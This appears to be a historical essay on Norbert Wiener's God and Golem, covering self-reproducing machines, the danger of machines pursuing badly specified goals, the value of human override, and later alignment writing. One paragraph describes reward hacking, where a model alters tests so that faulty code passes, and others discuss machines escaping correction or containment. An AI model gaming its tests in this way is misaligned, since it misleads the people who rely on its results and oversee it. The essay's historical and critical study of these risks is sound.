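John von Neumann had worked on the building problem in lectures in the late 1940s, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, including rigid bars, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut connections. The machine has three units. Unit A builds whatever a coded description specifies, unit B copies descriptions, and unit C controls the other two.

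To reproduce, the machine starts with a description of A, B and C together. C triggers B to make two copies of the description. A then uses up one copy as it builds a new A, B and C, and C attaches the other copy to the offspring and separates it from the parent. Given more parts, the offspring can repeat the process.

This answers an old objection that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, since it has to contain both a plan of its product and the means to build it. If the plan had to include a plan of itself, that plan would need to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoids this regress by having A follow the description as instructions while B copies it without interpreting it. He thought that machines below some critical size could make only simpler machines, but that larger ones could make machines as complicated as themselves or even more so.

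Von Neumann also explained why his machine copies a description instead of examining itself. It would have to stimulate each part to find out its state, and in an active machine this could set off changes elsewhere and spoil the original. Wiener's method deliberately stimulates a working machine, which it can do because it records only the machine's responses and excludes machines that a test might permanently alter.

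The chapter *From Idea to Reality*, part of a history of self-reproducing machines, criticizes Wiener's scheme because separate circuits do all the copying, and the behavior being copied plays no active part in its own reproduction. Von Neumann had warned against the underlying mistake, saying that a theorist who starts with parts that are too large and capable has "defined the whole problem away". Wiener starts with a very capable part, a blank white box that can imitate any machine of its class.

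Wiener could reply that all reproduction relies on its surroundings. He compares his black box to a virus, which makes copies of itself from its host's tissues, and a virus depends heavily on machinery the host has already built. W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, took this idea furthest in 1962, when he pointed out that even a yawn reproduces itself in a room full of people. But if a yawn qualifies, showing that a machine can reproduce in this sense achieves little. Wiener claimed that machines can make others in their own image, but he proved only that a machine's function can pass automatically to a prepared blank, which is less than most readers would take his claim to mean.

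Von Neumann's design was also incomplete. He set aside the questions of fuel and how to make the basic parts, and he worked out only one version in detail, a pattern on a grid of squares. *From Idea to Reality* puts the pattern's size at about 200,000 squares and dates its first computer implementation, with some simplifications, to 1995.

### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented his scheme to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that any likeness to life was superficial (p. 45). They said that a machine's function does not depend on the fine chemical structure of its iron and brass, while living matter is organized down to its molecules. They also knew that living matter multiplies when the two strands of a DNA molecule separate and each gathers the pieces it needs to rebuild the pair.

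Wiener agreed that the details were different, but replied that living things are probably not alive below the level of molecules either, and that a machine's fine structure does matter in solid-state electronics. He also thought that rejecting an analogy without showing it was unimportant was as risky as asserting one on thin evidence. He suspected that people resisted this analogy because being compared with a machine hurt their pride even more than Darwin's comparison with an ape (p. 47).

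Wiener was less successful when he tried to improve on the biochemists' account. He argued that a gene must communicate with the loose pieces around it, and suggested that radiation might carry the messages. In *Cybernetics* he proposed that the frequencies of molecular spectra might identify biological substances. Biochemists have since explained how DNA is copied without such signals. Matching bases form weak chemical bonds, and enzymes join them into a new strand. Von Neumann's scheme proved a much better model of heredity, because a cell also uses its DNA in two ways, reading it as instructions and copying it for the next generation.

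### Heredity without selection

On pages 27 and 28, Wiener lists what evolution by natural selection requires. Offspring must resemble their parents, they must vary in ways they can pass on, and some of the differences must affect survival. He later argues that his machines meet the requirements for heredity and variation (p. 48). No engineer can set a dial perfectly, so each copy differs a little from its original. That copy can serve as the original for another, which inherits its errors and adds new ones. The first copy, the white box, may look nothing like the black box, but later copies share the white box's structure as well as its function.

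Wiener doesn't say what would select among the copies. Without selection, errors accumulate with no tendency to improve the machine. If each copying shifts a dial by a random 1 percent or so, the setting will typically have drifted by about 10 percent after a hundred generations. A bad copy that remains stable leaves as many descendants as a good one, because outside apparatus does the copying and works equally well on both. In von Neumann's design, a random change to the plans for A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the plan for an extra device D, which the machine builds along with its offspring, can pass harmlessly to later generations.

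Samuel's checkers program came closer to selection than Wiener's copying scheme, because Beta took over Alpha's weights only when Alpha won. Nils Aall Barricelli had gone further at Princeton in 1953, with what *From Idea to Reality* describes as the first computer experiments in artificial evolution. He filled a row of memory locations with numbers that copied themselves into nearby locations, and groups emerged that could reproduce only together. In later experiments, when two groups competed for the same location, a simple game between them decided which one got it. In several runs a growing share of the groups played with some skill, though the results were inconsistent.

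Edward Moore had already worried about such evolution in 1956, when he proposed self-reproducing factories that would run on sunlight and raw materials along the seashore. He advised against letting them evolve, "lest [they] take on undesirable characteristics".

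## Why did Wiener expect machines to take orders literally, and who took up the warning?

Moore feared what machines might become if their makers let them evolve. In chapter V of *God and Golem*, Wiener describes a danger that could come much sooner, when a machine does exactly what someone asked for. He explains it with three stories about magic.

In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy has to fill a water butt. He remembers part of his master's spell and uses it to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works so well that the butt overflows, and the boy doesn't know the words to stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer returns (p. 57). He would have been safe if his order had included a stopping rule, such as to carry water only until the butt was full.

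In Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", an old soldier shows a couple a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. Soon a man from their son's employer tells them he has died in an accident at the factory, and that the company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away (pp. 58–59). The father got exactly the sum he named, so a stopping rule would not have helped. His mistake was to set no limit on how the money could come.

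In the story of the fisherman and the jinni, by contrast, the danger comes from the jinni's hostility, not from an order taken too literally. A fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni who once meant to make his rescuer rich but, after ages inside, has decided to kill him instead. The fisherman flatters the jinni into showing how he fitted in the jar, then claps the lid back on (p. 56). Nobody had given the jinni an order, so more careful wording would not have made him less hostile.

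Wiener nevertheless finds the same danger in all three tales. Magic is literal-minded, he says, and fulfills the words of a wish, "not what you should have asked for" or what you meant (p. 59). This fits the broom but not the jinni. It fits the monkey's paw only in part, because the soldier explains that a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so the cruelty seems to be part of the spell. Magic that was merely literal might have found the £200 in a forgotten bank account. A machine's search for the best way to meet its criterion neither favors nor avoids harm, so the machine will do harm if that is the easiest or surest way to score, as it often is in war.

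### Winning the war game

Wiener expected that a machine programmed to win a game would pursue victory under the rules and ignore everything else. In a war game, it would accept the extermination of its own side unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory (p. 60).

Suppose the game gives one point for each enemy city destroyed. Plan A destroys 60 enemy cities and loses 50 friendly ones, while plan B destroys 40 and loses none. The machine chooses plan A, by 60 points to 40. If the programmers subtract 0.3 points for each city lost, plan A still wins with 45 points. Plan B wins only if the penalty is more than 0.4 points per city. The programmers could therefore include survival in the definition of victory, as Wiener asks, and still get the disaster because they gave it too little weight.

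Nobody had the experience to set that weight. Wiener says that armies' war games had always lagged behind real war, and that atomic war had no experts because nobody had fought one in which both sides used the bomb. He also distrusted the motives of the people who would write the rules. Those who guessed the damage would be light could pose as patriots. If atomic war was pure self-destruction, generals would lose their purpose and missile companies their ideal market. He expected many of them to ask for the £200 and forget to mention the son (pp. 61–62).

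Wiener admitted that he had no direct evidence that either superpower planned to let a learning machine decide when to launch, only that he knew of nothing to contradict it. He repeated the warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published a few weeks before he died. In it he called the programming of war games by artificial criteria "top-level foolishness". He wanted machines that would work out the consequences of pushing the button in many different circumstances and, especially, indicate when not to push it.

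### Why people usually get away with careless wishes

People seldom say everything they mean, and usually they don't have to, because they can watch what happens and correct the request as they go. Wiener considered this kind of feedback central to human action. He thought careless wishes were most dangerous when the method is indirect and the result stays unclear until the end. If the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree (p. 62).

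People normally look ahead a little, act, and look again when new difficulties arise. If they cannot intervene once a machine is running, its designers must foresee every step. Wiener therefore rejected the hope that automation would spare people difficult thinking (p. 63).

Engineers in Wiener's day put much faith in fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way. A failing pump, for example, should empty itself instead of exploding. Wiener approved of these devices but thought they helped only against dangers that engineers already understood (pp. 63–64). The handle in the car can also work against a danger that no designer imagined, as long as the driver sees it in time.

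Wiener thought that a poor understanding of human purposes had done little damage while people lacked the power to carry them out fully (p. 64). His example comes from medicine. At a dinner, a group of doctors discussed the possibility of curing old age, which Wiener found terrifying. If the doctors got their wish, he thought, humanity could not survive the prolongation of every life, and doctors would have to decide in almost every case whose life to end. Patients would come to see their doctor as their executioner as well as their savior (pp. 66–68).

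### The article in *Science*

Wiener had made much of this argument four years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), using the war game, the three tales and a runaway car. He put more weight on speed in that article. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task.

Wiener explained that an off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator of a very fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information to know when he should. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be perfectly healthy but who cannot stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in.

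Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Like the broom, the factory was given an order with no stopping rule, but it is a poor example of a machine that is too fast for people, because the owner had six months to check his warehouse. The book's version of the argument fits such cases better because it doesn't depend on speed, and a slow machine is also dangerous if nobody checks its results until the end.

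In the article's best-known sentence, which follows the fairy tales, Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also used slavery to argue that machines might disobey, a separate danger from their taking orders literally. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. Clever Greek slaves, he reasoned, must often have dominated their Roman masters. He thought that as machines improved, the domination by machines that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century was coming nearer.

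### Samuel's objections

Arthur Samuel's own checkers program is one of the clearest examples of Wiener's point. Samuel fixed the scoring term for pieces by hand because, with its sign reversed, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces. As Samuel noted in 1959, learning would only have made it better at the wrong game. He described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task, and a machine cannot learn from practice that its task is wrong. Samuel would have noticed this mistake in the first game, but Wiener's war machine is more worrying because its mistake might not show until the war.

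Samuel rejected the warning in *Science* in September 1960, replying that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. This restated almost word for word the belief Wiener had attacked at the start of his article, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in.

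His reply works best against the argument about slavery, which seems to need a machine with aims of its own. It is much weaker against the argument about literal-mindedness. Wiener feared a machine that has only the intentions its programmer specified, because the programmer may have specified them badly. In the war game, losing one's own cities would be part of a subsidiary plan that follows correctly from the scoring rules.

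Wiener had made the same point before their dispute. In a 1952 paper, he wrote that the dangers of the machine came from our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form, not from "an independent will." In 1964, he told U.S. News & World Report that if people let machines outsmart them, it would be suicide, not assassination. The psychologist Steven Pinker later quoted Wiener with approval for placing the danger in "what man makes of" the machine. Pinker thinks that stories of AI conquest wrongly give machines the ambitions of an aggressive male primate. He may be right, but a machine without ambitions could still be dangerous, like the broom that nearly drowned the boy.

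The 1952 remark survives in Samuel's (1981) comments on that paper, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that events had shown Wiener's fears to be "largely unjustified", since the computer had done a great deal of good and none of the disasters had happened. This is fair evidence against anyone who expected disaster by 1981, but weaker evidence against Wiener's claim about what happens when people hand a badly stated goal to a machine they cannot correct. Samuel himself noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was "still not fully realized", so the bottle factory example had not yet been tested.

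Burck (1964) gave another reason for calm in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in the business magazine *Fortune*. He argued that a company that surrendered its judgment to a computer would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition is a form of feedback, and it may be enough for a bottle factory. But it corrects mistakes by ruining the firms that make them, and nobody could rely on this to correct a mistake in atomic war.

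### Machines that understand what people mean

Wiener's war machine receives its goal as a scoring rule and has no other information about what its owners want. Present-day language models have far more, so a user who asks one for a way to raise £200 does not have to add that his son should survive. In this sense, the most capable machines no longer interpret requests literally, the way the monkey's paw does.

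But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. Developers train these models to earn high scores, and a model can learn to raise its score in ways its developers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to fix a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests might alter the tests instead, because it follows the score too literally rather than the user's words.

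### Who took up the warning

Wiener had been citing the story of the monkey's paw for at least fifteen years before he published *God and Golem*. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he used it in an essay that the *New York Times* invited him to write in 1949. The editor rejected two drafts, and Wiener declined to combine them into a third. The same article claims that his concerns have "no doubt" influenced today's warnings about AI, but offers no evidence of a connection.

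Similar worries were common in the 1960s. Burck's *Fortune* article opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and never mentions Wiener. Burck reports a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that a computer might plan a highway from physical measurements alone and overlook its ugliness. He also quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who feared computers because they were "shallowly motivated", meaning that they pursued only the assigned problem, while human thought serves many motives at once. Both points are close to Wiener's, but people who had watched computers at work could have arrived at them independently.

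Later, some of the people most concerned about AI seem to have overlooked Wiener. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline from 2012, lists important new ideas about catastrophic risk from AI up to 1993 and leaves him out. It traces the idea of machines that follow their instructions with terrible results to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947). Williamson's robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. The timeline describes itself as incomplete, but leaving Wiener out would have been strange if its readers had thought of him as a founder.

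*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reads like a discovery, although people there had discussed AI risk for years. Its writer was "struck by the strong overlap" between the 1960 article and the forum's own themes, including an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the hidden complexity of wishes. Such overlap is weak evidence of influence, because anyone can take the idea of a genie from folklore. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, also used a genie with three wishes in a 1983 warning about programs that increase their own power, as quoted on Longterm Wiki.

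Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, drew most clearly on Wiener. He called his chapter in the essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019) "The Purpose Put into the Machine". He and Andrew Critch credit Wiener again in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies. They place Wiener's warning in a series that includes Butler's in 1863, Alan Turing's in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good's in 1966.

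Other researchers also cite the article instead of the book. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) credits it with an early description of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making a machine's goals match human values that people can hardly put into words. A survey of the field, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), says that Wiener "initiated" the concern there. That gives the article too much credit, since Williamson's story came out thirteen years earlier and Wiener had written his own *Times* essay in 1949. These works are too few to show which text researchers cite more often, but they would have good reason to choose the article, which appeared in a leading scientific journal and states the problem in one sentence. The nearest equivalent in the book, that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals", is in the middle of a passage about gadget-minded people and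 Roman slaves (p. 63).

The Marginalian (2019), a website of essays on literature and ideas, discusses the passage in the book where Wiener asks how anyone can put the right questions to an "inexorable machine" in advance. It connects his question with the moral choices engineers now face in designing self-driving cars.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues mention the monkey's paw at the end of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), though their quotation from Wiener matches neither *God and Golem* nor the 1960 article and probably comes from *Cybernetics*. Their main result is that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running it will harm people. If such a checker existed, someone could take any program and add an instruction to harm people once it had finished. The combined program would be harmful only if the original eventually stopped, so the checker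 could be used to tell whether any given program ever stops. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general method can do this.

The proof rules out a universal checker, but it leaves open whether engineers could verify a particular machine they had designed to be checked. It also has little to do with the old couple's mistake, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people have already written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of rules for keeping everyone safe. Wiener doubted that people could write such rules.
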